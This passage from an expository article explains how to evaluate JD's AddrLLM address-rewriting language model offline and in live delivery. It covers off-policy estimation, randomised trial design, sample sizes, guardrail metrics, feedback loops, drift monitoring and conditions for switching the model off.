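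Station accuracy probably meets the first condition for re-routing, because the rewrite affects the parcel's route only through the station. It doesn't meet the condition for successful delivery if the courier reads the rewritten text, since a missing room number can hinder delivery even when the parcel reaches the right station. Ignoring such differences can lead to large errors. In Persson and colleagues' test on a public archive of experiments from the news site Upworthy, raw language-model responses recovered only 39 per cent of the effect measured on people.

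### When the log contains only one outcome

Suppose JD wants to know whether printing the rewritten address on the label helps couriers deliver at the first attempt. Each courier read only one version of the address, and software cannot calculate what would have happened with the other. JD then needs off-policy estimation, which uses records from one way of making decisions (the old policy) to estimate the results of another (the new policy). *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) says the central difficulty is that the old policy's records are not a representative sample of what the new policy would do.

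The basic method weights each record by how much more likely its action is under the new policy:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [p_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × zᵢ

Here xᵢ is the typed address, the action aᵢ is the version on the label, and zᵢ is 1 if the first delivery attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. This is the same inverse weighting that corrects for uneven delivery records, applied to actions instead of places.

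For example, JD might print the rewritten address on a random 10 per cent of 10,000 labels. The new policy would print it on all of them, so each of the 1,000 rewritten labels gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and the other 9,000 get 0. If 820 of the 1,000 parcels arrive at the first attempt, the new policy's estimated first-attempt delivery rate is 10 × 820 / 10,000 = 82 per cent.

The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw² for weights w, is only 1,000, and the margin of error is about 2.4 points. If JD had used the rewritten address on 1 per cent of the labels, the margin would be about 7.5 points. If JD had never used the rewritten address, p_old would be zero and we could not answer the question from the records.

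*Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) found the same weakness in records from teaching software. When the new policy was far from the old one, the effective sample size fell and estimation methods disagreed. The paper recommends building some deliberate variation into a system while it collects data.

With language models, it is best to define the action broadly, such as "original" or "rewritten". If the action is the exact text, its weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If a new model makes each of 20 tokens 1.5 times as likely as the old model did, that address gets a weight of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and can dominate the estimate.

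#### Combining replay with a small experiment

The weights are valid only if the old policy's probabilities are known and nothing hidden influenced both the action and the outcome. JD's live records would not meet these conditions, because JD calls the model for suspicious addresses. Parcels with rewritten addresses might have more failed deliveries simply because their addresses were harder.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, offer a way around this for language models. They separate two questions: what a model would have written, and how well that text would have worked. Replay answers the first, and a small randomised experiment answers the second. For an input x and a model a, the expected outcome is

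q(x, a) = average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that model a writes for x

where r(x, m) is the average outcome in the experiment for input x and output m. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that these two sources are enough. A large log of past use can make the estimate more precise, but it cannot replace the experiment.

For the label question, JD would randomly choose which version of the address to print on each of a few thousand labels, then fit a model that predicts first-attempt success from the typed address and the printed text. It could then run a new rewriter on old addresses and score the output with that model.

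The proof requires that a rewriter affect delivery only through the text it writes, and that this text not depend on hidden facts about the customer once the typed address is known. Both requirements are reasonable for a program that receives only the address and the retrieved neighbours. It is harder to meet the third requirement, that the experiment include the kinds of text the new model writes. If the old rewriter never dropped a room number, the experiment provides no evidence about what happens when a new one does.

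### A minimum offline test

A company that wants to repeat JD's test could manage with the following.

1. Take two samples from a period after the training data end. A random sample of ordinary parcels gives the abnormal share and the damage rate, and a sample of misrouted parcels gives the correction rate. With 100,000 correct addresses, the margin for a damage rate of 0.1 per cent is about 0.02 points. With 10,000 misrouted ones, the margin for the correction rate is about 1 point. Both samples need to be larger if addresses cluster.

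2. Keep some housing estates and some kinds of error out of training altogether. *ReaGeo* trained only on the directions north, south, east and west. When the test used directions such as north-east, the share of predictions within 100 m fell from 32.6 to 22.4 per cent, while the share within 500 m hardly changed. A test with only familiar patterns, or only a loose tolerance, would have missed the drop.

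3. Compare the model with no rewriting, with a current language model that gets the same prompt and retrieved addresses, and with the best smaller model after training on the same reward.

4. Publish the numbers of repaired and damaged addresses, the result at the natural abnormal share, and the break-even share. Robustness needs at least two decimal places.

5. Calculate the differences address by address, with standard errors clustered by estate or building. If the model chooses its words at random, run it twice on the same addresses first. Any difference between the two runs is noise, and an improvement of that size should not count.

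6. Repeat the test with a second geocoder, and have people check several hundred of the rewrites that changed something.

7. Set the pass mark before looking at the results. A sensible one is that repairs exceed damage even at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, at the abnormal share the model will meet in use, and that the model loses no more room numbers than a limit fixed in advance.

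## Testing and running the model on live parcels

JD deployed AddrLLM for all parcels sent from Zhejiang province, about 2 million a day. A detector checks each address, and only the ones it flags go to the language model. Yang and colleagues published 60 days of monitoring, which included "618", a June sales event comparable to Black Friday. AddrLLM rewrote an average of 754 addresses a day and corrected over 40 per cent of them, a rate that stayed stable throughout. JD also ran the system in two cities, Yulin and Yangjiang, but Yang and colleagues give those results only as charts.

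Correcting 40 per cent of 754 addresses would avoid about 300 re-routings a day. At 22 cents each, that saves about $66 a day, or $24,000 a year. The live system runs on four RTX 4090D graphics cards. They must be idle most of the time, since 754 addresses a day is about one every two minutes. At an assumed price of $2,000 each, the cards would pay for themselves in about four months, not counting the cost of the rest of the server and the engineers. The saving could be smaller if some of the parcels with corrected addresses would have reached the right station anyway.

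### How much re-routing the detector catches

Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that the deployment prevented over 40 per cent of the re-routing caused by abnormal addresses. That follows from the correction rate only if the detector flags every address that would have caused a misrouting, which is unlikely. At a rate of 25,000 re-routings per 15 million daily orders, or 0.17 per cent, about 3,300 of Zhejiang's 2 million parcels would be misrouted. Avoiding 300 of them would reduce misrouting by 9 per cent. For the 754 flagged addresses to account for all the re-routing in Zhejiang, JD would have to handle about 66 million parcels a day nationwide, assuming Zhejiang's rate is average.

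The detector's origins also suggest that it misses many faulty addresses. Yang and colleagues cite a detector by Hong and colleagues that looks for addresses without a road or building. It would probably pass nested addresses and aliases as normal, because both contain plenty of detail. Hong and colleagues found addresses missing a road or building in 1.5 per cent of a sample. At that rate, Zhejiang would have 30,000 a day, 40 times as many as AddrLLM received. JD must therefore have changed the detector or set it to flag far fewer addresses, but Yang and colleagues do not explain how.

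Hong and colleagues could not measure what share of abnormal addresses their detector caught in live use, because nobody knows how many it missed. For re-routing, JD can find this number after delivery by counting the re-routed parcels whose faulty addresses the detector did not flag.

### Why JD does not rewrite every address

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for using the model only on flagged addresses. Language models need a lot of computing power, and JD did not want the core of its most critical system to rely on a model whose workings it cannot inspect. The computing load looks manageable, since the cluster from the offline test could process 2 million addresses in about 1.6 hours.

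A stronger reason not to rewrite every address is that doing so would probably damage more addresses than it repaired, since Zhejiang's estimated misrouting rate of 0.17 per cent is below AddrLLM's break-even share of about 0.23 per cent.

AddrLLM would damage very few of the flagged addresses. If 92 per cent of them are abnormal, as in Hong and colleagues' offline test, only about 60 a day are normal, and AddrLLM would damage one of those every two or three weeks. The rate could be higher, because normal addresses that get flagged tend to look odd, but even at 5 per cent AddrLLM would damage three addresses a day while repairing 300.

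JD could therefore flag many more addresses. Hong and colleagues designed their detector to avoid false alarms because one could stop a customer from placing an order. With AddrLLM, a false alarm only leads to a rewrite, which usually returns the address unchanged. If a looser setting flagged 20,000 addresses a day, including 2,500 that would be misrouted, AddrLLM would repair about 1,100 of the 2,500. It would damage 18 of the other 17,500 at 99.9 per cent robustness, or 175 at 99 per cent.

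JD can check this without risk by running the model in shadow mode, where it rewrites live addresses but dispatch ignores the output. After delivery, software compares the station chosen from the original address with the one that would have been chosen from the rewrite. With one day of Zhejiang's parcels, JD could measure robustness to within about 0.004 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether rewriting every address does more harm than good.

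### What a randomised trial would add

Yang and colleagues report no control group. Comparing results with earlier months would be unreliable, because a sales event like 618 changes the number of parcels and probably the kinds of address too. Shadow mode avoids this problem for the choice of station, since software can look up the station for the same parcel with and without the model's rewrite.

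Shadow mode does not measure what people do with the parcel. Sorting staff may already spot some faulty addresses and send those parcels to the right place, in which case the model saves less than the software comparison suggests. A rewritten label may also help couriers or confuse them. To measure these effects, JD needs to choose at random which parcels use the rewritten address.

#### Addresses, stations or weeks

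The simplest design assigns each flagged address to a group at random and keeps it there, so that a customer's repeat orders get the same treatment. *PageLLM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) split traffic by user ID for the same reason when testing a language model that arranges search results on a shopping site.

Treating one group of parcels may also affect the control group. If fewer parcels are misrouted, sorting staff have more time and may forward the control group's misrouted parcels sooner. A courier who reads "JD Headquarters" on one label may understand "JDH" on the next. Corrected addresses may also enter the database that JD's geocoder uses for everyone. All three effects would help the control group and make the model look less useful than it is.

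In Zhejiang the model should have little effect on sorting capacity. With half the flagged addresses in the trial group, it would prevent about 150 of perhaps 3,300 re-routings a day. JD can keep corrected addresses out of the shared database during the trial. Couriers' habits matter mainly if the rewritten text appears on the label.

If the model handled many more parcels, JD could randomise whole stations, so that all couriers and sorting staff at a station work under the same conditions. JD would have to assign each parcel by the station that the original address geocodes to, because the correct station is unknown until delivery and the station chosen from the rewrite depends on the model.

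Parcels at the same station tend to have similar outcomes, so randomising stations requires a larger sample. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of parcels per station and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. In 60 days the detector flags about 45,000 addresses. Spread over 5,000 stations, that is nine each, and with ρ = 0.05 the trial needs 1.4 times as many parcels. This design still misses some interference, because a re-routed parcel takes up time at two stations, which may be in different groups. Randomising cities would keep most such pairs together but leave far fewer units to compare.

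JD could also switch the model on and off for whole weeks. Everyone would then work under the same conditions, but 60 days contain only eight full weeks, and one big sale could decide the result. Some parcels dispatched in one week would need re-routing in the next. At 754 addresses a day, randomising by address is the best choice.

#### Guardrail metrics

The model should reduce re-routing without making anything else worse. For parcels, the important guardrails are:

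- the share delivered at the first attempt
- courier phone calls to customers
- parcels handed to the wrong household
- the time from order to delivery

A company should decide in advance how large a decline it will accept. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) describes a new ranking of shops and restaurants on a delivery platform. Its first version raised the share of visits that led to an order by 0.16 per cent and first-time orders from a shop by 5.5 per cent, but advertising revenue fell significantly. With another version, advertising revenue fell by 0.43 per cent. The paper presents the loss as confirmation that the ranking worked, because the older software that placed the ads had not kept up with the personalised results. That explanation may be right, but accepting such explanations after the fact leaves a company without a guardrail against losses.

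Finding no significant increase in harm is weak evidence of safety, since a small trial can miss a large increase. JD should instead require the upper end of the confidence interval to stay below the agreed limit. It also needs to allow for the number of guardrails, because testing ten independent ones at the 5 per cent level gives a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

#### How many parcels

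A common rule for comparing two equal groups is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

where n is the number of parcels per group, p is the average rate of the outcome across the groups, and δ is the difference to detect. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is 15.7. The 1.96 allows a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference that does not exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of finding one that does.

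With 754 flagged addresses a day, each group gets 377. The rates in this table are invented.

| Outcome | Without the model | With the model | Parcels per group | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-routing, if most flagged parcels go astray | 80% | 48% | 36 | under 1 |
| Re-routing, if few of them do | 10% | 6% | 736 | 2 |
| Failed first attempt | 15% | 17% | 5,376 | 14 |
| Delivery to the wrong household | 0.1% | 0.2% | about 24,000 | 64 |

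JD would know within days whether the model reduces re-routing, even allowing for the time parcels take to arrive. It would take two months to find out whether the model doubles the number of parcels sent to the wrong household. If it does, JD would expect about 48 such errors in the model's group by then, and 24 in the other. An increase from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent would take seven months to detect.

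JD can shorten the trial by leaving out parcels that the model could not have affected. It would run the model on both groups, use the output only in the trial group, and compare the addresses that the model changed or would have changed. If the model changes half the flagged addresses, and errors would be equally common in both halves without the model, the same extra errors raise the rate among changed addresses from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. The trial then needs about 8,000 changed addresses per group, or 16,000 flagged addresses, and takes six weeks instead of nine.

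JD should fix the trial's length in advance and run it for whole weeks. If JD instead checks the results ten times at even intervals and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level, the chance of a false finding rises to about 19 per cent. JD should still end the trial at once if it causes obvious harm.

### SalesLoop's 160-day trial

*SalesLoop* reports a long randomised comparison of the kind AddrLLM lacks. Its model ranks sales leads for a Chinese carmaker, whose sales staff prioritise the top 10,000 each day. The company had found that models with better offline scores often led to no more car sales, and the paper gives three reasons.

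Because past sales partly reflect the salesperson's effort, a model can improve its offline score by favouring people who are easy to reach but unlikely to buy. Offline tests also measured accuracy across all leads, but moving a buyer from position 20,000 to 11,000 makes no difference when staff concentrate on the first 10,000. Customers also change. Around the Chinese New Year promotions, the number of leads can shift by 40 to 60 per cent, and more of them are only browsing.

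SalesLoop retrains its model every month on the sales that followed its own rankings. The reward for a lead is

R = y × 1/log₂(r + 1) × (1 − τ/30)

where y is 1 if the lead converted within 30 days and 0 otherwise, r is the position the previous model gave it, and τ is the number of days until the conversion. A lead that ranked first and converted after three days earns 0.9. One that ranked 1,000th and converted equally fast earns 0.09.

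The trial ran from December 2025 to June 2026 in two provinces and covered 16.5 million leads. The company randomly assigned 280 sales specialists to either the retrained model or the original, which stayed unchanged throughout.

| | Province A | Province B |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists per group | 60 | 80 |
| Conversions with retraining | 2,142 | 2,653 |
| Conversions without retraining | 2,046 | 2,441 |
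| Difference | +4.7% | +8.7% |
| Difference up to the end of February | −3.0% | +4.4% |
| Difference from March | +8.2% | +10.5% |

*SalesLoop* reports both differences as significant (p = 0.047 and p = 0.002), using tests on weekly totals. The evidence for Province A is weaker than its p-value suggests, because if conversions were independent events, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 96 about 14 per cent of the time. The two provinces together show an increase of 6.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2.6 to 11.3 per cent. Differences in skill between specialists would widen that interval.

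In Province A, the retrained model trailed the old one for about 70 days, so a two-month trial would have favoured the old model. *SalesLoop* attributes the lag to a warm-up period, after which the benefits of retraining accumulate. But the early gap was only 19 conversions out of more than 1,200, so it may be noise, and the evidence that the benefit grew over time is only suggestive. The offline results show no growth, since the published scores are identical after one round of retraining and after four.

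A growing gap could also come from the unchanged model becoming outdated. The trial had no third group using a model retrained each month in the ordinary way. Such a group would have separated the effect of fresh data from that of the new reward and training method. In offline tests, ordinary training on fresh data raised the conversion rate of top-ranked leads from 6.37 to 6.61 per cent, while the full method raised it to 7.56 per cent. This suggests that the method matters more than fresh data, at least offline.

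### How much of an offline gain survives

SalesLoop's offline score was 18.7 per cent higher than that of the control group's model, and conversions rose by 6.9 per cent, a little over a third of the offline gain. The two figures measure different things, since specialists can also sell to customers outside the top 10,000.

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Steer*, measured the ratio directly for a system that adjusts product rankings at the online marketplace Shopee. In one round, the system gained 18.2 per cent offline, but the value of sales fell by 3.6 per cent in live use. Five rounds later, it gained 41.6 per cent offline and sales rose by 9.2 per cent, a ratio of 0.22. This second result is uncertain because it comes from about 12,000 product views in the early morning. A measure of advertisers' returns fell in each of the five later rounds, by up to 10.8 per cent.

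Offline and online results for address systems also differ, but the published figures rarely allow a fair comparison. *GeoGround* (Virinchi, Gulati and Saladi, 2026) reports location accuracy up to 4.86 times that of comparable models. In a two-week live test, location prediction improved by 0.4 percentage points and faulty-address detection by 0.5, which the paper estimates would save $3.09 million a year. The live comparison was presumably with the company's existing system, which may have been much better than the models in the offline test. The method in *Accurate customer address matching via weak supervision for geocode learning*, an Amazon study, found 15.57 per cent more matching addresses offline at the same precision. When Amazon used it to learn delivery locations, delivery defects fell by 11.78 per cent.

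AddrLLM's correction rate barely changed, from 43.9 per cent offline to over 40 per cent live. This is plausible because both tests measure whether an address leads to the right station, and no customer has to react to the rewrite. The reduction in misrouting may have fallen further, from 43 per cent offline to about 9 per cent in Zhejiang, probably because some addresses never reach the model.

A team that has run enough live tests can check which offline measures predict live results. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline and live results for 20 versions of a model that suggests code edits. An offline measure of undesirable suggestions seemed to track how often programmers dismissed suggestions. The relationship between another offline measure and a live measure changed sign between two phases of the project. The paper therefore does not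 treat its offline tests as a reliable way to rank versions by live performance.

In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) found a way to collect such evidence with fewer resources at the German retailer OTTO. They used a single model to serve several test groups, each with a different balance of offline scores, and checked which scores correlated with clicks, purchases and units sold. JD could similarly test rewriters trained with different reward weights to learn whether a higher text-similarity score leads to fewer courier phone calls.

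### When the model's rewrites enter the records

Once AddrLLM is live, its output can become training data for the next version. Most of the original rewriting examples came from the corrections of JD's location service. If JD logs AddrLLM's rewrites in the same place, the next model will learn to imitate the current one's rewrites, including the wrong ones. A wrong rewrite can also enter the address database and later appear among the ten retrieved addresses.

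Delivery coordinates offer some protection, but a rewritten label can influence them too. If it names the wrong building and a neighbour there accepts the parcel, the courier's position will make the wrong address look correct. Such errors add to those that occur without any model, such as false scans and the late confirmations by JD couriers described in *Discovering actual delivery locations from mis annotated couriers*.

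Whether such errors stay small depends on how many of them JD removes before retraining. Suppose each new version makes new mistakes in a share a of addresses and also repeats a share c of the previous version's mistakes. The error rate then follows

eₜ₊₁ = a + c × eₜ

and settles at a / (1 − c). With a at 1 per cent, the error rate settles at 2 per cent if half the old mistakes survive, and at 10 per cent if nine in ten do.

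SalesLoop has a stronger feedback loop because its rankings affect who buys. Staff give priority to the top leads, which makes those customers more likely to convert, and the next model learns that they were good leads. The reward strengthens this effect by giving a conversion about ten times as much credit if the old model ranked the lead first instead of 1,000th, so the new model learns very little from buyers the old one ranked low. *SalesLoop* suggests deliberately exploring uncertain leads in future work.

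JD can weaken its feedback loop by storing the customer's original text, the rewrite and the model version for every parcel. Training should always start from the original text, and a rewrite should enter the database only after a customer or a manual check has confirmed it. JD should also keep older records of misrouted parcels. As the model improves, the addresses it can fix will appear less often among recent failures, so a new version trained only on those failures could lose the ability to fix some of them.

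#### A small untreated group

After the trial, JD could continue to dispatch a random 5 per cent of flagged addresses without rewriting them. This would affect about 38 parcels a day and cause about 15 extra re-routings, at a cost of roughly $3. It would let JD keep measuring the model's benefit and collect records that the model's rewrites had not influenced. To be fair to customers, JD should change the addresses in this group every few months.

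One month would provide about 1,100 untreated parcels, enough to measure the difference in re-routing to within about 3 percentage points. Detecting rare harm with such a small group would take much longer. The increase in wrong-household deliveries from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent would take about eleven months to detect, compared with two months with equal groups. JD should therefore run the trial with equal groups before it reduces the untreated share.

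### Drift and retraining

New housing estates, redrawn station areas and new regional discounts change the addresses the model receives or the right answers for them. Updating the retrieval database handles new addresses but does not help with new kinds of mistakes.

The daily correction rate is too noisy to show small changes. With 754 rewrites a day and a true rate of 40 per cent, it would normally range from about 35 to 45 per cent. The weekly rate should stay between 38 and 42 per cent, so a fall to 35 per cent would be clear within a week.

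A lower rate could mean that the model has become worse at the same addresses or that the addresses have become harder. JD can distinguish the two by running the model each week on a fixed set of old addresses, using the current database and geocoder. If the result on the old set is unchanged, the incoming addresses have probably changed, and JD should look through the recent failures for a new pattern.

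SalesLoop retrains monthly because it has to wait 30 days for sales. JD gets its results within days but has too little new data to justify retraining every week. Its detector flags 754 addresses a day, or about 23,000 a month, compared with the 4 million records in the original alignment step. Frequent updates can also react to noise. Cheng and colleagues' system changes its settings about every four hours, and in one experiment the weight on advertising orders swung between 1.96 and 8.91. Staff still decide which settings to freeze for a longer test and whether to adopt them.

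Before replacing the model, JD should run the old and new versions on the same live addresses in shadow mode. Suppose the old version corrects 40 per cent of addresses and the new one 42 per cent, with 2 per cent corrected only by the old version and 4 per cent only by the new. By running both versions on the same addresses, JD could detect this difference with about 1,200 of them, in less than two days. If it tested each version on a separate group, it would need about 9,700 addresses per group and almost four weeks. JD should then use the new version on only a small share of flagged parcels at first, in case it affects couriers in ways that shadow mode cannot detect.

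### Switching the model off

JD should write down the conditions for switching the model off before they arise. The limits below are examples for Zhejiang's volume.

| Signal | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct addresses that the rewrite misrouted | More than 20 in a day | Stop using rewrites |
| Correction rate | Below 38% for a week | Run the fixed test set and review failures |
| Addresses flagged | Twice the normal number for that day of the week | Check the detector and any recent geocoder update |
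| Missing room numbers | Above the limit set before the trial | Put the customer's text back on the label |
| Model's response time | Too long for dispatch | Use the original address for that parcel |

The limit on the number of flagged addresses must allow for sales events, since the 618 sale could double that number even when nothing is wrong. Software can apply the limits on damage and response time, because more parcels would go astray while a person responded. For the other signals, someone needs to find the cause. If only one region is affected, for example after JD redraws its station areas, JD can stop rewriting addresses there and leave the model running elsewhere.

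The model is easy to switch off because the existing location service still dispatches every parcel. Without a rewrite, the service uses the customer's original text, as it already would for the untreated 5 per cent.
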